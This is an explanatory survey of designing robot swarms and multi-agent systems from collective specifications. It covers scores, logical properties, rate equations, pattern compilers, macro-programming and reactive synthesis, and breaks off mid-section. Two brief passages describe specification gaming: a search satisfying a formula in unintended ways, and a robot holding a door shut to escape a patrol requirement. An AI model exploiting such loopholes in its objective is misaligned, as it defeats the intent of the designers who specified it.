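# Designing groups of AI agents from a specification of the collective outcome

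## Specifying what a group should do and programming what each member does

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or computer programs in which each member senses, decides and acts for itself, usually without a central controller. One example is a robot swarm, made up of many simple machines that each react only to what is near them. A newer example is a team of language-model agents that pass work to one another in ordinary English. People build such groups to do jobs collectively, such as searching a collapsed building or containing an oil leak.

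Groups of AI agents are difficult to design because the requirement concerns the group, but a designer can program only its members. The global specification states what the group should achieve. An individual controller is the program, rule set, neural network or prompt that determines what one member does. Whether the controllers meet the specification depends on the members' encounters with each other and with their surroundings, which nobody can list in advance. IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université libre de Bruxelles, calls the manual design of swarms "more of an art than a science".

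### From the group to the individual

Casadei (2026), in *Macro-Programming Multi-Agent Systems*, separates two problems. The local-to-global problem is to predict what the group will do, given its members' controllers. Simulation can usually do this, though it is demanding. The global-to-local problem is to find controllers that produce a given outcome. Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, hold that in the general case nobody can tell what the individual robots should do to achieve a desired collective behaviour, because their interactions are too uncertain at design time. Ordinary software engineering, which derives the behaviour of the parts from a specification of the system, therefore does not carry over. They allow for exceptions under restrictive assumptions and for particular classes of task.

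Suppose, for example, that 20 small wheeled robots scattered on a floor have to gather in one place. They have no map, no memory and no way to send messages, only a sensor that registers whether another robot is straight ahead. A controller for such a robot consists of four numbers, which are the speeds of the left and right wheels when the sensor registers nothing and the two speeds when it registers a robot. In *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, Gauci, Chen and colleagues tried 21 settings for each number and ran each of the resulting 194,481 controllers in 100 simulations of ten robots. The best controller, which few people would have thought to write, reverses in a circle when no robot is in view and spins on the spot when one is. The more obvious rule, turning until a robot comes into view and then driving straight at it, did poorly.

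Steinberg and Solovey (2025) proved in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* that the obvious rule, turning on the spot until something appears and then driving toward it, always brings two robots together. The same rule can fail with four robots, because they can form two pairs in which the robots push against each other nose to nose, leaving a gap between the pairs that never closes.

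### One task, three specifications

"Gather in one place" sounds unambiguous until someone has to write it down. There are at least three ways to do so.

The first way to specify what a group should do is with a score. Gauci and colleagues used the share of robots in the largest cluster, counting two robots as neighbours if no third would fit between them. They also used dispersion, the sum of the robots' squared distances from the centre of the group, scaled by robot size. For their search, they added up dispersion over the run and gave later moments more weight, so a group still scattered at the end was penalised heavily. A formula that a search method tries to maximise or minimise is called an objective function.

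A group's goal can also be specified as a logical property, which is either true or false. In *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*, Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues (2012) put robots in an arena with two black spots, A and B, each big enough for the whole group. Their property was that within 1,000 seconds all the robots are in A or all are in B, and they wanted to maximize the probability of this. They also required that the complete gathering last at least ten seconds with a probability of at least 0.67.

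A target distribution specifies what share of the group should be on each patch of the floor. Hindes, Stantchev and colleagues (2025) use such targets in *Target-density formation in swarms with stochastic sensing and dynamics* and measure failure by the squared difference between actual and desired shares, averaged over the patches. For gathering, the target is 1 on one patch and 0 on all the others.

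The three give results that differ more than one might expect. The table shows these results for five possible outcomes with 20 robots. Each black spot counts as one patch, A is the target, and the squared differences are summed instead of averaged.

| Where the 20 robots end up | Share in largest cluster | All in A or all in B? | Squared error from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in A | 1.00 | yes | 0 |
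| 19 in A, one elsewhere | 0.95 | no | 0.005 |
| Ten in A, ten in B | 0.50 | no | 0.50 |
| Scattered singly, none in A | 0.05 | no | 1.05 |
| All in B | 1.00 | yes | 2.00 |

A single straggler makes the logical property false but barely changes the other two measures. A perfect gathering in B satisfies the score and the logical property, but it is the worst outcome in the table when measured against the target distribution, nearly twice as bad as not gathering at all. This is because only the target distribution specifies where the group should gather. A search algorithm optimizes for whichever formula it is given, and it may satisfy that formula in a way its writers did not intend, which is known as specification gaming.

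### Two separate questions about design

Discussions of design often treat two separate questions as one: whether design starts from the group or from its individual members, and whether a person or an algorithm makes the design choices.

*Top-down vs bottom-up methodologies in multi-agent system design* (Crespi, Galstyan and Lerman, 2008) gives the classic contrast between the two directions of design. A top-down designer starts from the state the whole system should reach, first assumes that every member has complete knowledge, and then replaces that knowledge with communication. A bottom-up designer starts from what the individual members need and can do, and lets the global behaviour emerge from their interactions. On a load-balancing task for robots, and under certain assumptions about communication and environment, the two approaches led to very similar solutions. Here, "top-down" has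 a somewhat wider sense and covers any method that obtains the individual controllers from the global specification, by derivation or by search.

Design methods also differ in who makes the choices. In hand design, a person writes the controllers or the agents' protocol, usually by trial and error. In automatic design, an algorithm produces them, and nobody intervenes once the specification is in place. Automatic methods include neuro-evolution, which evolves neural networks, and modular design, which assembles ready-made behaviours. Birattari and colleagues also recognise semi-automatic design, in which a person inspects the result, adjusts the method or the objective function and runs the search again.

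Top-down design by hand is the combination people tend to overlook, and language-model agents are its clearest example. Such an agent is a program that calls a large language model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, and feeds the results back to it. In a team, a prompt describes each agent's role, and the agents exchange messages or files. Developers can build these teams by hand with software frameworks. AutoGen, from Microsoft, organises a team as a conversation among agents. In CrewAI, the developer gives each agent a role and tasks. In LangGraph, the developer lays out a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges determine what runs next. The framework handles the routine work of running and connecting the agents, while the developer decides how many there are and which ones check the others' work.

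Suppose an expert draws a graph for writing software: a planner splits up the request, a coder writes each piece, and a tester runs it and returns any failures to the coder. The design is top-down because the expert started from the whole job and divided it into roles. It is also hand design, because the expert made every choice. A compiler could then derive each agent's local program from the graph, a step known as projection. Casadei points out that a centralised program does not have to run centrally. Projection would automate the translation, but the expert would still have designed the workflow.

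Real projects mix the two. Brambilla and colleagues started from their logical property, and then a person invented a rule under which each robot wanders at random, stops on a black spot, and leaves again with some fixed probability. Software searched for the best value of that probability, and for 20 robots the best value it found gave a 0.15 chance of gathering in time. The designers then changed the rule so that robots were likely to leave when they had few neighbours and to stay when they had many. With the new rule tuned in the same way, the chance rose to 0.79. Most of the gain came from a person's idea for changing the rule, even though the procedure was top-down throughout.

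How much of this one can hope to automate depends on how broad the task is. *Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024) uses the systems theorist Russell Ackoff's distinction between puzzles, problems and messes. A puzzle is to find rules that produce one particular collective behaviour, such as gathering, in a closed setting where the relevant factors can be known. A problem is to find a general method that solves many such puzzles, and automatic design is the field's main attempt at one. A mess is a tangle of problems that nobody can solve one at a time, such as getting large swarms to work out of the box in the real world, among people, animals and other machines, under regulation and at an acceptable cost. Ackoff's view that the right method will solve a puzzle is a little optimistic for swarms, because a puzzle may have no solution for robots with the given sensors.

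### Four strengths of assurance

The user of a finished group wants to know how far to trust it. IRIDIA lists the lack of formal methods for verifying and guaranteeing the properties of swarms among the field's main open issues. The available assurances differ in strength: a property can be proved for all runs, proved within bounds, proved for the average of a large group, or measured in tests. Only the first two are strict guarantees, meaning that the property holds for every run the stated assumptions cover.

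A property proved for all runs holds from every starting position and through every course of events that the assumptions allow. The first thing that can fail is the proof itself, which may rely on a false assumption that nobody noticed. Gauci and colleagues published a proof covering all runs of two robots with the reversing controller, and Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021), in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation*, still cited the two-robot case as settled. Steinberg and Solovey then found an error. The proof assumed that two robots circling close enough to each other must eventually meet, but they can travel round the same circle at the same speed without either ever coming into the other's line of sight. The controller failed in 4.24% of 10,000 simulations with random starts.

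The stated assumptions can also fail, which sometimes helps the designer. For any group of more than three robots, Daymude and colleagues constructed a deadlock, a state in which the robots block one another and none can move. With 20 robots, it consists of ten pairs standing back to back. No robot has another in view, so they all try to reverse. Steinberg and Solovey proved that no four-number controller gathers groups of every size. Both results assume perfectly regular motion. Daymude and colleagues report that the deadlocks do not occur in practice because real robots slip and jostle. Designers should not count on this, though, because in Steinberg and Solovey's simulations a ring of robots with one more trapped in the middle often failed to gather even with wheel noise and slippage.

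Proofs within bounds cover a finite model completely, but nothing outside it. They usually rely on model checking, in which software explores every state the model can reach. The figure of 0.79 for 20 robots came from a model checker and is exact for the model. When Brambilla and colleagues simulated the robots' bodies and movements, 53 runs out of 100 succeeded. The model had ignored the time robots spend avoiding each other and the fact that robots already parked on a black spot keep others out. For 50 robots, the model gave 0.25, while the simulation succeeded in two runs out of 100. The researchers could bring the model into line by lowering the chance that a robot reaches a spot, but they needed the simulation to work out by how much. A model can fail to match the robots, and here the match got worse as the group grew. The proof also covers only the group size that was checked, so a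 result for 20 robots implies nothing about 21.

For very large groups, it is practical to write equations for the share of the group in each place or state instead of following individuals. These equations are called mean-field models, and Elamvazhuthi and Berman (2019) survey their use in designing controllers in *Mean-field models in swarm robotics*. Theorems about such models concern the average behaviour of a group that grows without limit. In the model of Hindes and colleagues, better sensors keep reducing the error of an infinitely large swarm. In simulated swarms of 10,000 to a million agents, the error eventually levels off as sensors improve, and it does so sooner in smaller swarms. A group of twenty robots is far from the infinite limit, since each robot is 5% of the group. An average can also hide whether the robots gather in one place. If all twenty gather in A in half the runs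 and in B in the other half, the average is ten in each, the same as for a group that splits evenly every time.

The remaining method is testing, which needs no model of the robots but covers only the conditions someone tried. In *Evolving aggregation behaviours in multi-robot systems with binary sensors*, Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2012) ran two controllers on 20 real e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about seven centimetres across. Within ten minutes, an average of 86 to 89% of the robots, or 17 to 18 of the 20, were in a single cluster. Tests mislead when the conditions of use differ from those of the trial, a difference called the reality gap when the trial is a simulation. They also mislead when there are few runs. Brambilla and colleagues saw ten real robots gather in all ten runs, which is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about one in four.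 The result also depends on the specification used to score it. In later experiments by Gauci and colleagues, with 40 robots and 30 runs, 98.6% of the robots ended up in one cluster, which leaves about 17 of 1,200 outside. If success means that every robot joins the cluster, the same result could represent anywhere from 13 successful runs, if one robot strayed in each of 17 runs, to 29, if all 17 strayed in the same run.

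## Deriving individual rules from equations and target patterns

The global-to-local problem has no general solution, but for some kinds of goal a designer can model the whole group mathematically and derive from the model what each member has to do. This requires assumptions about the robots and their surroundings.

### Switching rates for a required ratio

Suppose 30% of a group of robots should be at site A and 70% at site B, and the robots can't count one another or send messages. The designer gives every robot the same two switching rates, which are the chance per second that a robot at A leaves for B (here 0.07) and the chance per second that a robot at B leaves for A (here 0.03). Assume for now that travel takes no time.

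Let x be the share of the group at A. Each second, a share of 0.07x leaves A and a share of 0.03(1 − x) arrives from B, so x changes at the rate

dx/dt = 0.03(1 − x) − 0.07x = 0.03 − 0.10x.

This is a rate equation like those chemists use for reactions. The share at A stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, at x = 0.03/0.10 = 0.3. From any other starting point, the gap between x and 0.3 shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.10t). The relaxation time, in which the gap falls to about 37% of its starting size, is therefore 1/0.10 = 10 seconds. If all the robots start at A, 56% of them are there after 10 seconds and 33% after 30 seconds.

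The split depends only on the ratio of the two rates, and how fast the group settles depends only on their sum. With rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the group would settle ten times as fast, but the robots would also make ten times as many journeys. They keep switching even after the group settles, because the equilibrium is a balance between departures and arrivals.

For the same reason, the number of robots at A keeps fluctuating. Each robot switches independently, so in the long run the number at A behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Its average is 0.3N and its standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7 × N).

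| | 20 robots | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Average number at A | 6 | 300 |
| Standard deviation | 2.05 | 14.5 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 34% | 4.8% |
| Chance of the exact split at a given moment | 19% | 3% |

The equation gives the correct average in both columns, but if the work at A needs at least five robots, a group of 20 will have too few there about 24% of the time. A group of 1,000 that needs at least 250 there will almost never have too few.

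In *Bio-Inspired Group Behaviors for the Deployment of a Swarm of Robots*, Berman, Halász and colleagues applied the idea to a more elaborate model, which biologists had fitted to house-hunting ants. When a colony loses its nest, some ants assess new sites and recruit others to the site they have found. Once the recruiters for a site reach a certain number, called a quorum, they switch to carrying nestmates there, which is faster. In the original equations, all the active ants end up at the better of two sites. Berman and colleagues wanted robots to split between the sites in a ratio of 4 to 5, so they added a term that lets recruiters for the better site switch to the other one.

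They then solved for the new rates, requiring that the desired split be an equilibrium and that a group with a quorum at both sites keep both. They adjusted the rest of the equations so that a group starting from any other distribution reaches a quorum at both sites. The result therefore covers every starting distribution, but it applies to the equations, which describe an infinitely large group that travels instantly.

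Travel time leaves fewer robots at each site but has little effect on the ratio between sites. In the 30/70 example, a five-second journey each way would leave 25% of the robots at A, 58% at B and 17% travelling. Berman and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale when they added realistic delays to their equations, with about 2% of the active robots always between sites. Delays can also make such a system oscillate, though this one did not. The random variation in robot numbers was close to what coin-tossing would produce. With 52 active robots, the standard deviation of the number at the smaller site was 14% of the average, and with 832 it was 4%. Sixteen times as many robots should cut the relative spread by a factor of four, and the actual factor was 3.6.

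Errors in the rates are more serious. If worn motors reduced the rate of leaving A from 0.07 to 0.05, the group would settle with 37.5% at A, and the robots would have no way to notice. Where switching depends on robots meeting, as it does in recruitment, the equations usually also require a well-mixed group, in which any robot is equally likely to meet any other. *Abstractions, Analysis Techniques, and Synthesis of Scalable Control Strategies for Robot Swarms* (Berman, 2010) makes this assumption for most cases where robots interact, and extends some of the modelling to groups spread unevenly in space. The two-site example does not need the assumption because its robots ignore each other.

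All these tests were simulations. Berman and colleagues treated the robots as points that could not collide, and a central program decided which robot would switch next. They point out that each robot could make the same random choices itself, but they left collision avoidance and quorum estimation for a fuller model. Berman's thesis includes a simulation in which 20,000 robots rearrange themselves into the figure 8. In another, about 24% of the robots were travelling at any moment after the group had settled, which gives an idea of how much travel constant switching can cause. Designing for two sites takes only school algebra, while the ant-inspired version took control theory and a set of measured rates.

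Every robot in these examples runs the same program. *Global-to-Local Design for Self-Organized Task Allocation in Swarms* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2022) allows different programs within one group. The user states what share of the group should work on each task, and the method computes a mixture of robots with different fixed controllers, drawn from a large but finite set, whose combined behaviour comes close to the target. The designer does not have to invent a controller, because the effect of each type on the group is already known. The resulting distribution is again approximate, and Valentini and colleagues checked it with simulated agents. Casadei cites this work as a solution to the global-to-local problem for one kind of task.

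### Checking a rule against stated properties

A rate equation gives the average, but a designer may need to know the probability that every robot arrives. Property-driven design, which Brambilla and colleagues used to gather robots on one of two black spots, provides that probability by keeping count of individual robots. The developer writes down the required properties, then builds a model of the group and revises it until the properties hold. Once they do, the developer programs simulated robots and then real ones, returning to the model whenever a later stage contradicts it.

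The properties are written in a probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time and how likely it is. The gathering requirement for N robots looks like this:

`P=? [F<=1000 (a=N)|(b=N)]`

Here a and b are the numbers of robots on the two spots. `F<=1000` means "at some point within 1,000 seconds", the vertical bar means "or", and `P=?` denotes the probability to be computed. A similar formula with `G`, for "throughout", expresses the requirement that the gathering last ten seconds.

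The model is a Markov chain, in which a robot moves between places with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A robot is on spot A, on spot B or elsewhere, and its chance of finding a spot is that spot's share of the floor. Since the robots are identical, the software only has to count how many are in each place. For 20 robots this gives 231 combinations, few enough to examine every one, whereas tracking each robot separately would give about 3.5 billion.

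Brambilla and colleagues' first rule gave robots a fixed probability of leaving a spot. It failed the ten-second requirement for every group size they tried. Its chance of gathering the robots in time was 0.75 for ten robots and less than one in 10,000 for 50. They learned this before writing any robot code. The second rule, under which robots tend to stay where they have many neighbours, met the requirement at all three sizes and raised the chance for ten robots to 0.95. All 100 simulated runs with ten robots then succeeded. The model also helped them choose the hardware, because it implied that a robot needs only wheels, a floor-colour sensor and a sensor for nearby robots.

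Brambilla, Dorigo and Birattari (2014) repeated the whole procedure for foraging, in which robots collect objects, and again went from the model to simulation to real e-pucks. This makes property-driven design the best tested on physical robots of the methods described here, but it also leaves the most to the designer. A person has to think of the rule, decide what the model can safely leave out, and translate the finished model into a program for the robots. Brambilla and colleagues say this last step depends mainly on the developer's ingenuity and expertise. In 2012 they listed deriving the individual behaviour from the collective one as a problem for the future. Software that constructs a controller directly from a logical formula is a separate area of research.

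### Compiling a pattern into local rules

Some goals fix the arrangement of the group as well as its proportions. *Automated Global-to-Local Programming in 1-D Spatial Multi-Agent Systems* (Yamins and Nagpal, 2008) presents a compiler that takes a target pattern and produces the rule every agent should follow. The agents stand in a row. Each has one of a few states and perceives the states of all agents within a fixed distance, the sensing radius. The rule is a table that gives an agent's next state for every view it might have.

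Yamins and Nagpal require this table to bring the row to the pattern and keep it there, whatever the initial colours and the order in which the agents act. It applies only if every agent keeps getting turns and the pattern exists for a row of that length. A table that meets this requirement also repairs damage automatically, since a damaged row is another starting point.

Such a table exists only if the pattern is locally checkable, meaning that there is a list of acceptable views such that the whole row is correct whenever every agent's view is on the list. This condition is necessary because every agent must stop changing once the pattern is complete, and an agent can use only its own view to decide when to stop.

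In a repeating pattern of one black agent followed by three white ones, written 1000, the middle white agent sees white on both sides at radius 1 and has to accept that view. The agents would then also accept a stretch of white agents of any length. Radius 2 is enough, because every view of five agents in the correct pattern includes a black one, so an agent that sees five whites can tell that something is wrong. In general, a repeating unit needs a radius of at most half its length.

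Suppose the left half of the row should be black and the right half white. With radius 2, a row of nine black agents and nine white ones is correct, so every agent must stop. In a row of nine black agents and five white ones, every agent has a view that also occurs in the correct row, so they all stop there too, even though the row is wrong. A larger radius does not help, since the same thing happens in a longer row. Yamins and Nagpal conclude that no local rule of this kind can reliably form a pattern that depends on a proportion.

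That includes a boundary 30% of the way along the row, even though two switching rates easily produced a 30/70 split. These agents must stop in exactly the right arrangement every time, whereas the switching robots reach the ratio only on average and never stop switching.

For patterns that are locally checkable, Yamins and Nagpal proved by construction that a suitable table always exists. In the simplest case, a wave of correct states spreads from the left end, as each agent next to a correct stretch works out which state has to follow. In other patterns, more than one state can follow. Suppose a row of 22 agents should consist of units of 100 followed by units of 1000. The first wave uses only units of 1000, which leaves two agents over at the right end. A signal then travels back and changes the first unit to 100, and a new wave starts, which leaves three agents over. The next wave, with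 two units of 100 and four of 1000, fills the row exactly, and the agents stop.

The agents themselves carry out this brute-force search, which can take time exponential in the length of the row. Yamins and Nagpal mention a faster version that takes time proportional to the length. The constructed rule needs a radius of at most 2r + 2, where r is the smallest radius at which agents can check the pattern, and a few extra states.

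Designers can reduce the sensing radius agents need by giving them more memory. If the agents in the 1000 pattern have four states instead of two, they can form a repeating 1234 pattern. This contains the same information, but each agent can check it at radius 1 by seeing whether its neighbours have the right numbers. For longer repeating units, each agent can store several copies of the pattern, shifted against one another, which give it information about agents it cannot see.

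| Pattern | States per agent | Radius needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 repeated | 2 | 2 |
| 1000 repeated, encoded as 1234 | 4 | 1 |
| 100000000 repeated | 2 | 4 |
| 100000000 repeated, in three shifted copies | 8 | 1 |
| Left half 1, right half 0 | 2 | no radius is enough |

The user only has to give the compiler a few sample rows and a distance over which the agents should preserve the samples' features. *Engineering Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems*, by Nagpal, Yu and Yamins, describes a demonstration version that accepts two-dimensional patterns and works out the smallest memory and radius the agents need. A poorly chosen distance can still produce the wrong pattern. In the sample 100000010000001000000, for example, each 1 is followed by six 0s. If the distance is 4, the compiler infers this intended repetition. If the distance is 2, it infers a looser pattern, in which the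 1s can be irregularly spaced with at least four 0s between them, and produces a rule that is provably correct for that pattern instead of the intended one.

This result has the strongest proof in this section but applies to the narrowest setting. The agents have fixed positions and fixed neighbours, can tell left from right, and read each other's states without error. Yamins and Nagpal implemented the compiler in software and did not run its rules on robots. They report that local checkability remains a necessary condition in more complex spaces, but that constructing the rules there is harder.

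*Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms* (Coppola, 2021) applies a similar idea to robots that move and sense only the relative positions of close neighbours. The designer breaks the pattern into the local views that a robot can have when the pattern is complete, called desired states. A robot in any other state keeps acting, and the pattern is complete when all the robots are in desired states. Coppola checks the rules for safety, deadlocks, and livelocks, in which robots keep moving without ever completing the pattern.

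An evolutionary algorithm then adjusts the robots' choices to make desired states more likely, using a model of what a single robot senses. The computation needed to evaluate a rule therefore grows with the number of possible local views, not with the size of the swarm. Coppola also applied the approach to aggregation, consensus and foraging, and tested pattern formation on simulated small drones.

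The hardware can undermine such a derivation. Coppola also worked on a sensor that lets tiny drones locate one another by radio, but it fails when two drones fly parallel to each other. A rule that assumes robots always know where their neighbours are would also have to keep these drones from flying parallel. In the early version of the method, the designer had to supply the desired states and the local model by hand. Coppola later used data to train a neural network that estimates the whole swarm's performance from what its members sense. This reduces the need for expertise, but the link between what individuals sense and how the swarm performs is then learned rather than derived.

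### Programming the group as one machine

The compilers described so far accept only patterns. In macro-programming, a programmer instead writes an ordinary program for the whole group, with instructions such as "form a circle around the leader", and software works out what each robot should do. Casadei regards Yamins and Nagpal's work as a prelude to one branch of macro-programming, aggregate computing, in which every device runs the same program in repeated rounds. In each round, a device reads its sensors and its neighbours' latest messages, computes a result, and sends a message of its own.

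A basic building block of such programs is the gradient, which gives every device its distance from a source. The source sets its own value to 0. Every other device adds each neighbour's value to its distance from that neighbour and keeps the smallest total. In a line of drones 100 metres apart, the values settle at 0, 100, 200 and so on. If one drone fails, the others recalculate their values from their remaining neighbours.

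*MacroSwarm* (Aguzzi, Casadei and Viroli, 2024) presents a library of swarm behaviours built from blocks like this one. The main blocks choose leaders, spread information outwards from a source and collect information at one point. To form a V, for example, the leader collects its followers' positions, computes where each should be and sends back directions.

Earlier work had proved that these blocks are self-stabilising, meaning that their outputs settle at the correct values once the inputs and the connections between devices stop changing, whatever went wrong before. Combinations of these blocks are self-stabilising too, so programmers who use only these blocks don't have to prove that each new program has the property.

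Because robots move, the connections between them may never stop changing. Aguzzi and colleagues deal with this problem by assuming that the group moves in small steps and that the computation settles before each new step. If every step also brings a robot closer to its target by at least some fixed distance, the group will reach the formation to within a stated error. They argue that roughly correct directions are enough, as long as only finitely many steps lead away from the target. How fast communication has to be for a given speed of movement remains an open research question, so a user cannot yet calculate whether the computation will settle before each new step in a particular fleet.

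The simulations used 49 drones on a distorted grid in a square kilometre, with a communication range of 200 metres and a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour. When up to 30% of the drones were removed halfway through, the rest rebuilt their formations, although this could take around 1,000 seconds. The V held its shape until 40% of messages were lost. Smaller faults did more damage when combined. With 10% of messages lost and position readings off by about five metres, 20% of the drones in the V were out of place. Circles held up much better because information has a shorter path between the leader and the other drones.

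Long communication chains are the weak point because they violate the assumption behind the proof. Aguzzi and colleagues give the example of a drone at the end of a line, ten relays from the leader, where one lost message can leave it without valid directions for ten more steps. If each relay took a second, a drone flying at its top speed of 5.6 metres a second could travel 56 metres before a message got through.

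Aguzzi and colleagues also programmed a rescue mission in which 50 explorers and five "healers" form teams, search an area and attend to emergencies. The program is short and consists almost entirely of instructions to teams. It worked under ideal conditions, but the drones left some emergencies unattended when message loss was heavy and position errors were large. The simulator left out friction and the robots' physical bodies, and the library had not yet been tried on real robots.

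Macro-programming changes the kind of expertise a designer needs. A designer using MacroSwarm still has to decide how teams form, what shape they take and when they switch activities, but does not have to work out how messages should travel. Casadei notes that no empirical studies have yet tested whether macro-programming helps human developers, and that aggregate computing seems hard to apply to groups with different kinds of members.

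Language models might take over some of the programming. Casadei cites a 2025 experiment in which Aguzzi and others taught a model aggregate programming through prompts, then gave it collective tasks. It solved some, but was severely limited as the tasks became more complex or abstract. Newer models may well do better. Even so, the proof of self-stabilisation would show only that the program settles on the result it defines. A person would still have to check that this is the result intended for the group.

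## Synthesising controllers from logical specifications, and the proven limits

In property-driven design, a person thinks of a rule and software checks it against a logical formula. In reactive synthesis, the software starts from a similar formula and builds a controller that satisfies it by construction. If no such controller exists, the software reports that, whereas a person working by trial and error might keep trying indefinitely.

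### A game against the environment

Suppose a robot has to patrol two rooms, and other people open and close the door between them. The designer writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, which also uses `G` for "always" and `F` for "eventually". Together, `G F` means "again and again, for ever". With `&` for "and" and `!` for "not", the patrol is:

`G F room1 & G F room2 & G !(crossing & closed)`

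The software treats this formula as the winning condition of a two-player game. In each turn, the environment sets the door and then the robot moves. The robot wins if the formula holds over the whole infinite run. The software plans for an environment that always makes the worst possible move for the robot. *Robotic Collaboration Through Scalable Reactive Synthesis*, by Kavraki and Vardi, uses the same set-up for robots that work alongside people.

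To solve the game, the software works backwards from the goal. It marks every situation in which the robot can reach room 2 on its next move, whatever the environment does. Then it marks the situations from which the robot can be sure of reaching a marked one, and continues until it finds no more. Because the robot has to keep returning to both rooms, the software repeats the calculation, keeping only situations from which the robot can reach each room and then still reach the other. If the starting situation is one of those kept, the controller is a table of the winning moves.

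In this example the robot loses, because the environment can keep the door closed for ever. The formula is unrealisable, meaning that no controller satisfies it. The designer can repair it by adding the assumption `G F open`, so that the robot has to patrol only if the door keeps opening. The winning controller then waits at the door and crosses when it opens.

Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, built controllers for single robots this way, guaranteed to work in every environment that meets the stated assumptions. When possible deadlocks rule out a controller, the method in *Collision-Free Reactive Mission and Motion Planning for Multi-robot Systems* generates assumptions itself, as a minimal, readable list of conditions under which the robots can still do the task. Assumptions can create loopholes, though. A robot able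 to hold the door shut could satisfy the repaired formula by doing so, because it would then not have to patrol.

Bansal, Namjoshi and Sa'ar (2020) note in *Synthesis of Coordination Programs from Linear Temporal Specifications* that solving such games for linear temporal logic in general takes, in the worst case, time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Many designers therefore use a fragment called GR(1), in which the system must meet certain requirements if certain assumptions hold, as in the repaired patrol. The number of steps then grows at most with the square of the number of states, but the number of states still doubles with every yes-or-no fact the designer adds.

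### Planning for regions instead of robots

Moarref and Kress-Gazit (2019), in *Automated synthesis of decentralized controllers for robot swarms*, adapt synthesis to swarms by reasoning about regions of the floor. In one example, 12 robots move among seven regions (three offices, two labs, an equipment room and a corridor), which allows 7¹² arrangements, almost 14 billion. The method records only whether each region contains at least one robot, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 combinations however many robots there are. The drawback is that the formula cannot specify numbers of robots, so it cannot express a 30/70 split.

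A smaller example with five regions, A to E, shows how the method works. The whole swarm must keep gathering in A, every robot must keep visiting E, and some robot must keep visiting B. No robot may enter D, and no robot may be in B while another is in E. The software first synthesises a single plan for the whole swarm, which goes from A to B, E, C and back to A. It then checks each move. Robots do not all arrive at once, so during the move from B to E there would be some in each. The software forbids that move and synthesises a new plan, in which the swarm goes from A to C, E and back to C, then splits between A and B before gathering in A.

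Next, the software divides the plan into one program for each of the two groups and adds points where the groups wait for each other. Both groups wait in C on the way back from E, because otherwise one could reach B while the other was still in E.

This stage also catches plans that no finite swarm could carry out. Suppose robots can move from A to B and from B to C, but never back. A plan in which B repeatedly empties and refills while A and C stay occupied may satisfy the formula, but each refill takes a robot from A that cannot return.

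For the 12 robots, the software took 11 milliseconds to compute the plan and 47 to compute the waiting points. Computation time grew exponentially with the number of regions but linearly with the number of gathering requirements. It also depended on how many plans the software had to discard. On a four-by-four grid with five randomly chosen pairs of regions that robots could not occupy at the same time, the time ranged from 1.7 seconds for a single attempt to 78 seconds for 22 attempts.

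Chen, Moarref and Kress-Gazit (2018), in *Verifiable Control of Robotic Swarm from High-level Specifications*, ran such plans on real robots. Each robot heads for its next region, and a safety filter changes its velocity as little as possible to keep it a minimum distance from the others. In a trial with nine robots, a central computer calculated all the velocities together, on the assumption that every robot would carry out its command. After 122 seconds one robot stopped, probably because of a network delay or wheel slip, and this caused collisions. In another trial, each robot calculated its own velocity, and a single failure did not cause such collisions. They ran only one trial of each kind, but the difference fits the mathematics, since a robot that calculates its own velocity does not rely on a joint solution. Chen and colleagues cannot guarantee that robots won't get stuck among several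 walls.

Moarref and Kress-Gazit assume a static, known environment, so the game no longer has an opponent and each group repeats a fixed sequence of moves. In *Distributed Control of Robotic Swarms from Reactive High-level Specifications*, Chen, Sun and Kress-Gazit extend the approach to swarms that react to events. Software again synthesises a central plan, and neighbouring robots hold auctions to decide which of them goes where.

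### Planning for whole swarms

A region-level plan does not determine the robots' exact paths. *Swarm-STL* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) plans these too, using signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities such as position. A requirement might be that at least 20 agents, no matter which, reach a certain area within a minute.

The method describes each swarm by its centre and an ellipse that encloses all its members. On a flat floor this takes seven numbers, two each for the centre's position and velocity and three for the ellipse. Tracking 30 agents separately would take 120. *Temporal Logic Planning and Control of Robotic Swarms by Hierarchical Abstractions* (2007) had used a similar summary, the swarm's centre and spread, with centralised communication.

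The software looks for waypoints, arrival times and ellipses that satisfy the specification. It adjusts the waypoints and times with the ellipses fixed, then adjusts the ellipses, and repeats until the plan satisfies every condition. If the whole ellipse is inside the target area, every agent in it is too.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that the agents can follow the plan. All members of a swarm start each leg at rest and apply the same acceleration as the centre, so they always have the same velocity and the swarm moves like a rigid body. Agents that start far enough apart therefore stay so, and those that start inside the ellipse stay inside.

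The proof is simple because it assumes the difficult parts. It assumes that a tracking controller keeps the centre close to the planned line, and that the agents can rearrange themselves without colliding when the ellipse changes shape between legs. The agents move relative to one another only during these changes, so collisions within a swarm are most likely then. The method can also miss solutions. The search may reach its iteration limit without finding a plan even though one exists. The method also checks each swarm separately, so two swarms of 15 do not count as meeting a requirement for 25 agents.

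In simulation, planning for four swarms took 36 to 45 seconds, whether they contained four or eight agents in total. A method that plans for each agent individually took 0.6 seconds for four agents and 141 seconds for six, and found no solution for seven within 15 minutes. Cheng and colleagues also planned for 70 agents in four swarms. Adding agents to existing swarms adds little planning time, though adding swarms makes the problem larger.

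### When members see different things

Software can plan centrally for a known environment because no agent has to react to something that another cannot see. This can change when agents see different things. Suppose agent A sees a light, which the environment sets to 0 or 1. Agent B has to output the same number immediately, but it cannot see the light and has no channel to A. A single controller that both saw the light and set the output could do this easily.

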